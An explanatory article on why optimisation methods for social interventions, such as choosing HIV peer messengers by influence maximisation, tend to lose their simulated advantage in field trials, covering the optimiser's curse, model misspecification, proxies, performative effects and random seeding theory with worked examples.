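# Why optimisation methods that win in simulation underperform in real social deployments

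## How an intervention is optimised in a model and tested in the field

Optimisation methods for social interventions are algorithms that choose which people should receive something scarce, such as a phone call, an inspection or a place on a course. For example, a drop-in centre for homeless young people might want its clients to pass on HIV prevention advice to each other. Each client who takes on this role needs half a day of training and seven weeks of support, so the centre can train only about 15% of those who enrol. Public health programmes have usually chosen the most popular people. In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to propose whom to train instead.

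Researchers normally compare such an algorithm with the older practice in a computer model before trying it on people. An advantage in the model may not carry over to the field. Some field trials have favoured the optimised method, some have found no detectable gain, and many could not have detected a difference even if there was one.

### Model, objective and search

All of these methods have the same three parts. The model describes how people behave, such as who talks to whom and how often one person passes advice to another. The objective is a number that the model yields for each possible choice, such as the expected number of clients who hear the advice. The search looks for the choice with the highest number.

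*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes twelve years of work on this pattern, much of it on security patrols. For patrols, the model is an attacker who watches the guards and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The objective is the guards' expected payoff, and the search is for the patrol plan that maximises it. For weekly health calls, the model may be a restless bandit, in which people's states change whether or not anyone calls them.

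The last stage of their work is a field test, because the model is "necessarily a simplification of reality". In one of their projects, officers on the Los Angeles rail system could not follow the computed patrols against fare evasion, because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting them and the model did not allow for interruptions. The team built a new model that did, and in a 21-day comparison in 2013 the new patrols caught significantly more evaders than the usual ones.

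### Two models of how advice spreads

The model for the drop-in centre starts from a network, which is a list of people and the pairs of them who are in contact. A person's degree is the number of their contacts. A seed is a person the programme informs or trains first, in the hope that the advice will spread from them.

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) uses two models of spread that are still standard. In one, the independent cascade, the seeds know the advice at the start. Each person who has just heard it gets one chance to inform each contact who has not, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p. The process stops after a round in which nobody new hears it.

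In the linear threshold model, the influence of a person's contacts adds up. Each contact has a weight, and the weights total at most 1. Each person also has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and adopts the behaviour once the combined weight of the contacts who have already adopted it reaches that threshold. The threshold is random because the modeller does not know how easily each person is persuaded. *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) includes one of many variants, in which a person may turn against the message and spread the negative version, which neither standard model allows.

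Influence maximisation is then a short problem to state. Write f(S) for the expected number of people who end up informed when S is the set of seeds, and choose S to

maximise f(S), subject to |S| ≤ k,

where k is the number of messengers the centre can train. Solving it is harder. A centre with 100 clients and 15 places has about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible sets, and Kempe and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that finds the best set in reasonable time on every network.

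### Why the greedy algorithm comes within 63% of the best

The greedy algorithm picks seeds one at a time, each time adding the person who raises f the most. Its seeds are guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which means that a new seed never adds more when there are already more seeds in place.

Suppose the best set of k seeds would reach 100 people, and the greedy algorithm's picks so far reach 40. Extra seeds never reduce the spread, so adding all k of the best seeds to those picks would reach at least 60 more people. By diminishing returns, their separate gains, each counted from the current 40, sum to at least 60, so at least one of these seeds would add 60/k people or more. The greedy algorithm picks the seed with the largest gain, so each step removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall. After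 k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original shortfall is left, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy algorithm is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 63% as many people as the best set. The guarantee is higher for small k. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) gives it as 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 75% for two seeds.

Kempe and colleagues showed that the independent cascade has diminishing returns by letting chance decide, before the process begins, which links would pass on the advice. Deciding this in advance makes no difference to the expected spread. A person hears the advice exactly when a chain of these successful links joins them to a seed. For any one set of successful links, a new seed adds only the people it can reach and the earlier seeds cannot, and this group never grows as more earlier seeds are added. Returns therefore diminish in every case, and so they also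 diminish on average. The same is true of the linear threshold model, because its thresholds are random. If everyone instead has the same known threshold, such as half of their contacts, the guarantee no longer holds. Kempe and colleagues report that no efficient algorithm can then be guaranteed to achieve any worthwhile fraction of the best value, unless P = NP.

Seddighin (2026), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, and Zhang (2026), in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, independently found search algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the 63% (1 − 1/e) guarantee. Their running time is roughly proportional to the size of the network, however many seeds the budget allows. Zhang developed the result in exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On networks where influence can run one way along a link and not the other, beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard,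 so the guarantee has little room to improve there.

The guarantee compares two values of f, both calculated from the model, so it does not cover how advice spreads among the people at the drop-in centre. If the network has the wrong links, or advice does not spread as the cascade assumes, the greedy seeds still achieve at least 63% of the maximum value of f, but f is then the wrong quantity to maximise.

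Even in simulation, the size of the greedy algorithm's lead depends on the model of influence. Kempe and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship, and set the strength of influence by simple rules rather than inferring it from data. In the linear threshold model, the greedy seeds reached about 18% more people than the highest-degree seeds, many of which were close together and reached the same people. In an independent cascade model with a 10% chance of influence passing along each link, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further high-degree seeds added almost nothing. Beyond 12 seeds, picking people at random did better than picking the most connected.

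### Seven people, worked by hand

A small network shows the same effect. Ana and Ben know each other, and both know Carla and Dev, who do not know each other. In a separate circle, Ella knows Femi and Gus, who have no other contacts. Ana and Ben have degree 3, Carla, Dev and Ella have degree 2, and Femi and Gus have degree 1. The centre can train two people, and p is 0.5.

The most connected pair is Ana and Ben. Carla and Dev each hear the advice with probability 3/4, because each misses it only if both Ana and Ben fail to pass it on, which has probability 1/4. The advice cannot reach anyone in the other circle. The expected number informed is 2 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3.5.

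Now take Ana and Ella.

- Ben can hear from Ana directly (probability 1/2), through Carla (1/4) or through Dev (1/4). All three routes fail with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32, so Ben hears with probability 23/32.
- Carla hears directly from Ana with probability 1/2. Failing that, she depends on Ben, who must have heard directly or through Dev (5/8) and must then pass the advice on (1/2). That makes 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 × 1/2 = 21/32. Dev's chance is the same.
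- Ana's circle therefore contributes 1 + 23/32 + 21/32 + 21/32, or about 3.03, and Ella's contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.

The total is 5.03, and no pair does better. Two seeds in the same circle can reach at most that circle's four or three members, and Ana (tied with Ben) and Ella are the best single choices in their own circles. The greedy algorithm finds this pair. It picks Ana first, for 3.03. Ben would also have been worth 3.03 as the first pick, but after Ana he adds only 0.47, while Ella adds 2.

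Suppose, though, that these seven people act on advice only after hearing it from two different contacts. Seeding Ana and Ben brings in Carla and Dev for certain, but seeding Ana and Ella brings in nobody, because no one else hears from two people.

| Seeds | Expected number informed, independent cascade with p = 0.5 | Number who act, if everyone needs two contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben (most connected) | 3.50 | 4 |
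| Ana and Ella (best in the cascade) | 5.03 | 2 |

The ranking reverses even though the network is correct in every detail and the search made no mistake. Diminishing returns also no longer hold, since Ben adds one person when chosen alone but three when chosen after Ana.

### What a field trial adds

A simulation can run the same simulated population twice, once with each set of seeds. This is impossible at a real drop-in centre, and most of a field trial's design is there to compensate.

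The trial first needs a baseline method to compare with the algorithm. At the drop-in centre, this is the usual practice of training the most popular clients. Comparing the algorithm with no programme at all would test whether messengers do any good, but not whether the algorithm chose them well.

Researchers then assign the methods at random. This balances the groups on average, even on characteristics nobody measured, and lets statisticians calculate how easily chance alone could have produced a given difference. When advice spreads by conversation, assigning individuals makes little sense because people in one arm of the trial talk to people in the other. A cluster randomised trial instead assigns whole groups, such as villages, schools or clinics. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, identify such contamination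 between arms as the most common reason for using the design. Another reason is to measure the total effect, including on people whom the programme reaches only through others, which is the effect that matters for a seeding method. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, extend the argument to any algorithm that allocates a scarce resource, since it acts on a population rather than on one person at a time. They concede that the ideal trial is often infeasible because the partner organisation may consist of a single group.

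A trial that assigns whole groups needs more people than one that assigns individuals, because people in the same village resemble one another and each extra villager adds less information than someone from elsewhere would. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ the correlation between its members. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, a trial needs about six times as many people. Adding groups helps more than enlarging them. Hemming and Taljaard put the minimum at eight groups, four in each arm. With fewer, a test based purely on the random assignment cannot reach the usual 5% level of significance, whatever the results.

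Trials also have to account for people who do not follow the plan, such as a young person whom the algorithm picks but who never turns up for training. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) defines intention to treat as analysing everyone who was randomly assigned, in the group they were assigned to. Dropping the centres where training went badly would mean comparing the algorithm's easiest cases with everyone else. It is also fair to count no-shows against an optimised method, because a plan that picks people who do not come is a worse plan.

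The researchers must also choose an outcome to measure. Wilder and Zhou observe that projects often settle for what a digital platform already records, such as whether people engage with health messages. They ask researchers to show how such measures are linked to people's welfare. They also distinguish trials from pilots. A pilot can show that a system is feasible and reveal practical obstacles, but it is usually too small and too loosely designed to show that the system is effective.

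Studies often report yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 1/2 means odds of 1. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, and a value of 1 means no difference. Readers can easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of an arthritis drug to which 59% of patients responded, against 26% on placebo. The odds ratio was 4.0, but a patient on the drug was only 2.2 times as likely to respond.

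The 95% confidence interval around an estimate is the range of effects compatible with the data. If the interval around an odds ratio contains 1, the trial has not ruled out that the two methods do equally well, but it has not shown that they do. Wilder and colleagues compared groups whose messengers the algorithm had chosen with groups that had no messengers. They estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 for one form of unprotected sex, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.98. Their best estimate is a 31% reduction in the odds, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 2% to 51%.

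### The sim-to-field gap

A method's simulated advantage is how much better it does than a named baseline in the model used to test it. For Ana and Ella against the most connected pair, this is 5.03 − 3.50 = 1.53 people. The field advantage is how much better the method does than the same baseline when researchers try both on real people. If the seven do in fact need to hear from two contacts, this is 2 − 4 = −2 people. The sim-to-field gap is the simulated advantage minus the field advantage on the same outcome, which in this example is 1.53 − (−2) = 3.53 people.

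A method with a positive gap can still be the better choice. For example, an algorithm that leads by 18% in the model and by 10% in the field has a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap can also be zero, or negative if the lead is larger in the field than in the model.

The subtraction is seldom this simple in real studies. The objective f counts the people who hear the advice, while a trial of HIV messengers measures what people do afterwards, which influence maximisation does not predict. The field advantage also has a confidence interval, so if a trial's results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain, the size of the gap is equally uncertain.

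## Why the best option in a model tends to disappoint

A method's advantage can be smaller in the field than in simulation for at least five reasons. The search may pick an option that the model overestimates by chance. The model may have the wrong form, which more data of the same kind would not correct. The objective may be a convenient measure that only partly tracks the real goal. People may change their behaviour once the programme starts. Finally, staff may be unable to carry out the algorithm's plan as specified. Several of these problems can affect one project, but each shows up differently in the data.

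### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Even when estimates are right on average, anyone who acts on the highest one can be disappointed. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and calculated its size in simple cases.

Suppose a health department compares ten outreach plans, each of which would actually bring in 10 extra patients a week. The department estimates each plan's effect with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 3. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the department picks a plan that it estimates will bring in about 10 + 1.54 × 3 = 14.6 extra patients a week, but that brings in 10.

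Real plans usually differ in value. If their true values also vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, and the winner's estimate averages 10 + 1.54 × 4.24 = 16.5. True differences and errors contribute equally to this spread, so half of the winner's lead is real and the plan is worth about 13.3. The department still gained 3.3 patients a week over a plan picked at random, about half the 6.5 it expected.

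| Number of plans | Winner's estimate, if all are truly worth 10 | Winner's estimate, if true values vary | Winner's true worth, if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 13.3 |

The result does not depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b the option that is truly best. The estimate for c is at least as high as that for b, and the true value of c is no higher than that of b, so c is overestimated by at least as much as b. If the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of b averages zero, so the overestimate of c averages zero or more. That average is above zero whenever there is some chance of choosing an option worse than b.

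The effect is smaller when the options are easier to tell apart. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The 2006 paper gave the average excess as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) attributes to a mistake in their simulation.

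The disappointment is also smaller when the options share errors, because shared errors raise or lower all the estimates together. At the drop-in centre, there are 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of messengers. If the errors in their estimates were independent, the winning set's estimate would be more than eight standard deviations too high. The true figure must be far lower, because many of the sets share members and every estimate relies on the same network and the same chance of passing advice on.

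The same bias appears when an algorithm searches for a policy in a simulator instead of comparing a list of estimates. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines control policies trained entirely in a physics simulator. Even if the engineers' guesses at the physical parameters are right on average, training adapts the policy to the errors in those guesses, so the policy's simulated performance is too high on average.

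Analysts can test whether selection inflated an option's estimated value by choosing the option with one set of data and estimating its value again with a second, independent set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the second estimate is right on average. A drop from the first estimate to the second suggests that selection inflated the first, and the drop should be larger when there were more options or less data.

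Reusing the old data to evaluate a policy is no substitute for testing it on new data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) simulates policies that assign people to one of many options, and compares ways of estimating their benefit. Evaluating a policy with the prediction model that produced it overstated the benefit. Retraining the model on random resamples of the same data did not help, and for one common type of model the bias stayed just as large. Inverse probability weighting uses only past cases in which a person received what the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those in which that choice was less likely. It was unbiased, but with small samples and many options, too few cases matched for the estimate to be useful.

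Even randomised trials need the correction if someone selects among them afterwards. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the estimated effects of experiments that Meta selects for launch tend to be too large, especially when the experiments are small for the effects they are meant to detect.

### What shrinking the estimates can correct

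The standard correction moves each estimate towards the mean before anyone chooses. If true values vary with standard deviation τ and errors with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

mean + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − mean).

In the example both are 3, so the factor is 1/2 and the winner's estimate of 16.5 becomes 13.3, which is what the plan is worth on average. When all the plans are equally good, τ is 0 and every estimate shrinks to 10, their true value. The corrected figure is the average true value of all options that would produce such an estimate. It already allows for the luck that helped the winner, so choosing the option with the highest corrected figure adds no bias.

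Shrinking the estimates can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 17 and an error with standard deviation 6, and another has an estimate of 14 and an error with standard deviation 1.5. With the same mean and spread of true values as before, the first estimate shrinks to 11.4 and the second to 13.2, so the department should prefer the plan with the lower but more reliable estimate.

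The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed spread of true values. If the department believed τ was 6 when it was really 3, it would shrink the winner only to 15.2 and would still be disappointed. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the analyst's aim. It separates three aims, including estimating the selected option's value accurately and losing as little as possible through a poor choice.

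Shrinking cannot remove an error that every option shares. Suppose the department's model overstates the number of eligible patients and so adds 4 to every plan's estimate. The average estimate is now 14, the winner's is 20.5 and the shrunken figure is 17.3, but the winning plan is still worth 13.3. The spread of the estimates has not changed, so the department cannot detect the mistake from them alone.

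A constant error of this kind cancels out of the simulated advantage because it raises the baseline by the same amount, but many shared errors do not cancel. Among the seven people in the worked example, Ana and Ella reached 1.53 more people than the most connected pair when each contact passed on advice with probability 0.5. If the true probability is 0.25, their advantage is only 0.58 people, so the simulation ranked the two pairs correctly but made the advantage about 2.6 times too large.

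### A model of the wrong form

Errors due to chance shrink as data accumulate, but errors in the model's rules remain. We saw the second kind with the seven people who act only after hearing from two contacts, a pattern called complex contagion.

*Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (2022) divides the error in a policy's estimated value into estimation bias, which is present before anyone optimises, and optimisation bias, which comes from choosing the policy with the best estimate. A wrong model causes estimation bias, and a search then tends to select policies whose value the model overestimates.

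Using the same model to choose an option and to grade it hides the problem. Researchers who reconstruct objects from scattered waves call a similar practice the "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* describes it as generating artificial test data with the same model that the reconstruction method assumes. The method may then do well only because its assumptions are true by construction. A seeding algorithm that assumes an independent cascade model has the same advantage when researchers test it on cascades simulated with that model.

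Small errors in a model can also build up over time. Suppose that each week a simulated person has a chance ε of departing from what the real person would do. After t weeks, the chance that they have diverged is at most about tε. Over H weeks, the error in the total outcome could reach roughly εH²/2, so a programme four times as long could have an error sixteen times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formal version, the simulation lemma, whose bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. This is a worst case, and many simulations will have smaller errors.

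A second form of the lemma adds a term for how far the tested policy differs from the one in use when the data were collected. This is a problem for optimisation, which is meant to find policies unlike the usual one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must cross a space divided by a wall with one small gap. A simulator trained on random movements is inaccurate around the gap, which every successful route must use. The proposed algorithm finds such inaccurate areas and directs further training to them. Decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to, has a related aim.

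If an option's advantage persists when analysts apply the same model to fresh data, but disappears when they evaluate the same choices under different rules or in the field, the model is probably wrong. Checking its intermediate predictions can help locate the fault. For example, if people with one informed contact almost never adopt a behaviour, but people with two often do, the cascade model is the wrong description.

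### A proxy in place of the goal

A programme can have an accurate model and still optimise the wrong quantity. Suppose a department wants healthier patients but can count only how many of its calls they answer. It counts the calls perfectly, so the optimiser's curse does not affect its figures. But some plans might get more answered calls partly because they give better health advice and partly because they time the calls more conveniently. If these two effects are independent and vary equally, the same arithmetic applies as for the ten plans, and half of the winning plan's lead is unrelated to health.

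More data cannot help, because the count of answered calls is already exact. If the patients who answer most readily are those who need the advice least, the plan with the most answered calls may even do less for health than an average plan. Similarly, teaching software can predict students' answers accurately while its lessons teach them nothing, so predictive accuracy is a poor objective for choosing it.

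When this is the cause, the method keeps its simulated advantage on the proxy in a field trial but shows little or no advantage on the goal. Measuring only the proxy would make the method look successful.

### When people respond to the policy

Optimisation can also change the behaviour on which its model depends. Economists met this problem when they used large statistical models to simulate government policies. These models have the form

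y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, e<sub>t</sub>),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, e is chance and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the past, such as how much households spend out of extra income. To compare policies, an economist changes x and leaves θ alone. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ summarises people's decisions, and that these depend on what people expect policy to be. A change in policy therefore changes θ as well.

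His best-known example is the relationship between inflation and output. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes a general rise for higher demand for its own product. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%. Years of 5% inflation will then be years of high output, and a model fitted to those data will predict that permanent inflation of 5% raises output permanently. But once firms expect 5%, they no longer mistake the price rises for higher demand, and output returns to its normal path.

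A simulation that ignores people's responses can also understate a policy's effect. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment by treating any change in the credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that firms know to be temporary, which gives them a reason to invest while it lasts. He calculated that introducing a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the usual method implied.

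Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this is no evidence that they can compare policies, because the policy rule usually stays the same over the period being forecast. He thought people's responses would be predictable only if they understood the rule, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". How much his argument matters in a given case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists, for example, disputed that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

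Machine learning has a more general version of the idea, which does not require people to reason about policy. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. When a video service predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers, which makes the forecast wrong.

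In the formal theory, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whatever the model. If φ is the model in use now and θ is its proposed replacement, the error of θ after deployment is

error of θ on D(φ) + (error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)).

A test on existing data measures only the first term. The bracket is the change that deployment causes. For example, an inspectorate might visit only the restaurants that an accurate model predicts will break hygiene rules. Restaurants rated low-risk may notice that nobody comes and become careless, which records from before the change could not have shown.

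The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data. For example, a road might carry 80 cars a minute when the forecast is zero, and lose one car for every two in the forecast. A forecast of 80 then produces 40 cars. A new forecast of 40 produces 60, a forecast of 60 produces 50, and the forecasts settle at 53.3, where prediction and outcome agree. If more than one driver stayed away for each car in the forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions on its shape.

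A model that has settled in this way is called performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it helps produce. A different model would produce different data and might do better on it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily far from the best one, and gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error after deployment. An organisation could therefore retrain its system until the predictions matched the records and still have a poor one.

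Some optimisation methods, such as the one behind the security patrols described earlier, include the response from the start, but the calculation is only as good as its assumptions about how attackers think. The sign that a model has left the response out is that its predictions become less accurate from launch for the people the programme reaches, but not for a comparison group.

### Plans that staff cannot deliver in full

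The interrupted patrols on the Los Angeles rail system were a failure of delivery. Incomplete delivery can reduce a plan's lead over the alternatives by more than the proportion left undelivered. If each chosen messenger in the seven-person example turns up for training with probability 0.7, independently of the other, Ana and Ella reach 3.52 people on average, and the most connected pair, Ana and Ben, reach 2.99. Ana and Ella's advantage falls from 1.53 people to 0.53, a loss of almost two-thirds, though each messenger has only a 30% chance of being absent.

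Ana and Ben are in the same circle, so either can stand in if the other fails to turn up, but nobody replaces Ella in her circle if she stays away. The cascade model treats the overlap between Ana and Ben as waste. An algorithm that assumes perfect attendance removes such overlap wherever it can, so its plans may be more fragile than the cruder ones they replace. One response is robust optimisation, which looks for plans that perform acceptably under a range of conditions.

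Analysts can check for this cause by running the model again with the people who received the training. If the simulated advantage then drops to about the level seen in the field, delivery is enough to explain the shortfall. If it remains high, they would need to look for other causes.

### Where optimisation should keep its advantage

These mechanisms suggest that an optimised method should do best in the field when feedback is fast, the programme can measure its goal directly and the choice rests on few modelling assumptions. Fast feedback lets a team re-estimate the chosen option's value on new data, notice changes in behaviour and fix a plan that staff cannot follow. Direct measurement avoids the need for a proxy, and fewer assumptions make it less likely that the model has the wrong form. It also helps if the options' true values differ by more than the error in their estimates.

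In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues worked under similar conditions to choose the order in which an educational game presents concepts. They compared policies on existing data, using an unbiased method that did not depend on any one way of representing the student, and then deployed the best policies to 2,000 students. The adaptive policy raised a measure of achievement in the game by a statistically significant 32% over the random and expert baselines. That measure was still a proxy if the goal was what students could do outside the game.

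The three conditions can conflict. Results that arrive quickly are often proxies, such as clicks or answered calls, while better health may take years. Methods with few assumptions also need more data, as the noisy results from inverse probability weighting showed. All three conditions are hard to meet when choosing messengers in a social network. The advice takes weeks to spread, its effect on health is difficult to observe, and the choice depends on both a map of who knows whom and a theory of how people influence one another.

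## When the choice of seeds matters, in network theory

Even a programme with a complete map of who knows whom may gain little from choosing its seeds carefully. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) shows this for the independent cascade, the model in which each newly informed person gets one chance to inform each contact. On a broad range of large random networks, either a few extra seeds picked at random spread the message further than the best possible seeds, or even the best seeds do not spread it far.

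The result helps a programme decide whether to pay for a survey of who knows whom or skip the survey and train a few more people. An earlier version of the paper, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), cites an estimate that mapping the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

### The theorem and an outline of its proof

The simplest version concerns n people, where each pair is in contact with the same probability, independently of every other pair. People have d contacts on average and pass the message to each with probability p, so pd is the average number of contacts to whom a person would pass it. The number of seeds, s, must be small compared with n/log n. The theorem describes what happens as n grows:

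- If pd is above 1, s + x random seeds do at least as well as the best s seeds. Here x can be any number that keeps growing with the network, however slowly.
- If pd is 1 or less, the share of people whom the best s seeds inform shrinks to zero.

The "best" seeds here are better than any algorithm could find, because an imaginary planner picks them after seeing which contacts will pass the message on. A real algorithm can know at most who is in contact with whom and how likely they are to pass the message on.

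As in Kempe and colleagues' proof of diminishing returns, we can pick at random, in advance, which links will pass on the message. Deleting the other links splits the network into clusters, and a seed informs everyone in its cluster and nobody else. When pd is above 1, a standard result about random networks guarantees that one giant cluster contains a fixed share S of the population and that every other cluster has at most a constant multiple of log n members.

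The all-knowing planner puts one seed in the giant cluster and the others in the next largest ones. Because s is small compared with n/log n, those other clusters add a negligible share of the population, so the planner reaches barely more than S. The s + x random seeds all miss the giant cluster with probability (1 − S)^(s + x), which goes to zero as x grows, so they reach S too. When pd is below 1, there is no giant cluster, and even the planner's seeds reach only a negligible share of people.

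### One perfect seed against three random ones

Suppose that 10,000 people have 10 contacts each on average and pass the message to each contact with probability 0.2, so that pd is 2. A person is outside the giant cluster only if none of their successful links leads into it. The number of successful links follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and each leads into the cluster with probability S, so

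1 − S = e^(−2S),

which gives S = 0.80. This is both the share of people whom a large cascade reaches and the chance that a random seed starts one, since a seed starts one exactly when it belongs to the giant cluster.

One random seed therefore starts a large cascade with probability 0.80, two with probability 0.96 and three with probability 0.99. Kolumbus and Solomon (2017), in *Phase Transition in the Maximal Influence Problem*, give the expected share informed by k random seeds as S × [1 − (1 − S)^k], leaving out the small clusters. That makes 63% for one seed, 76% for two and 79% for three, while the all-knowing planner's single seed informs 80%. Three random seeds therefore do about as well as one chosen with perfect knowledge. They do slightly better than one chosen realistically, since the most connected person in such a network would have about 24 contacts and would start a large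 cascade with probability 0.98.

If p is lowered to 0.08, pd falls to 0.8. A random seed then informs 5 people on average, counting itself, and the most connected person informs about 11. Even the seed chosen by the all-knowing planner would usually inform fewer than 100 of the 10,000 people.

Nobody in these networks has an exceptional number of contacts, but a few extra random seeds can also nearly match targeting in a network with hubs. In a star, for example, one person at the centre is in contact with everyone else, and the others know only the centre. If p is 0.5, seeding the centre informs about half the population, and one random seed informs about a quarter on average, because it reaches the centre only half the time. Six random seeds fail to reach the centre one time in 64, so on average they inform about 98% as many people as seeding the centre does. A hub has so many contacts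 that random seeds are likely to include some of them. Akbarpour and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with a few very well-connected people, and prove similar results for networks where friends of friends often know each other.

They also ran simulations on real networks. In a part of Facebook with nearly 4,000 people and p at 5%, 10 random seeds reached more people than 11 seeds chosen by diffusion centrality, which scores people by how far a message should travel from them. The most central people tend to reach the same people, as the highest-degree seeds did in Kempe and colleagues' network of physicists. On village networks from India, using a spread model that other researchers had fitted to the take-up of microfinance, 11 random seeds reached 169 households and 10 central ones reached 175. These comparisons somewhat favour random seeding, because the greedy algorithm would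 have avoided the overlap that limited the central seeds' reach.

### How many extra seeds are "a few"

The theorem holds however slowly x grows, but it does not give the size of x needed in a particular network, which depends heavily on pd. The same equation for S, with pd in place of 2, gives the following figures for a large random network.

| Average number of contacts to whom a person passes the message (pd) | Share informed by a large cascade | Random seeds needed for a 95% chance of starting one |
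|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 16 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 2 |
| 3 | 94% | 2 |

Just above 1, a well-placed seed can replace more than a dozen random ones. Kolumbus and Solomon found the same pattern when they compared the greedy algorithm with random seeds on artificial networks and five scientific co-authorship networks. The greedy algorithm did substantially better only near the critical value of p at which large cascades become possible. Among theorists in high-energy physics, it informed at least an extra 1% of the network for only 11% of the values of p between 0 and 1, and at least an extra 10% for fewer than 4% of them. The range of p in which it helped narrowed as networks grew.

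These percentages are not a health programme's chances of being in that range, because they give equal weight to every value of p, including values near 1. Few programmes can expect nearly every conversation to succeed. If realistic values are mostly low, a programme's chance of being near the critical point is higher than these percentages.

*Just a Few Seeds More* also describes only the average over random networks, and only cascades that reach a sizeable share of the population, as *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) points out. A particular network may differ from a typical random one. Suppose a town consists of ten equal groups with no contact between them, and any seed informs its whole group. Ten seeds, one in each group, inform everybody. Ten random seeds miss some groups and inform 65% of the town on average, and it takes 29 random seeds to inform an average of 95%.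 The planner would gain a great deal from a list of each group's members, but a map of every friendship would add nothing more.

A small programme may also be unable to make up for random selection by adding seeds. The drop-in centre could train only about 15% of its clients and had no spare places to fill at random. Fifteen seeds among 100 people are also not few in the theorem's sense.

### Rare conversation and short deadlines

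When people seldom pass a message on, targeting regains a relative advantage. In the example with pd at 0.8, the most connected person informed about 11 people and a random seed informed 5. Both reach far too few people for a campaign that wants to inform all 10,000. But a programme that hopes to inform a few hundred people with 50 seeds could nearly double its reach by choosing the 50 most connected people instead of a random 50. Matching that reach with random seeds would take about 40 more of them, because there is no giant cluster through which a random seed's message could spread widely.

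A short deadline has a similar effect even when people talk readily. In the earlier network with pd at 2, a random seed has informed two others on average after one round of conversation, while the person with 24 contacts has informed almost five. After two rounds, the totals are about 6 and 14. Given more time, the random seed's message would usually reach the hubs and then everyone they know, but a short deadline ends the spread before it can catch up.

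In the star, if the process ends after one round, seeding the centre informs half the population, while a random seed informs at most one other person. Akbarpour and colleagues prove a weaker result for a fixed number of rounds, where random seeding may need a multiple of s seeds instead of s plus a few. The multiple can grow with the network, though more slowly than log n. In their simulations on the Indian villages, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to catch up when the process stopped after one or two rounds, always fewer than 9 after three rounds, and always fewer than 7 after four.

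### When one contact is not enough

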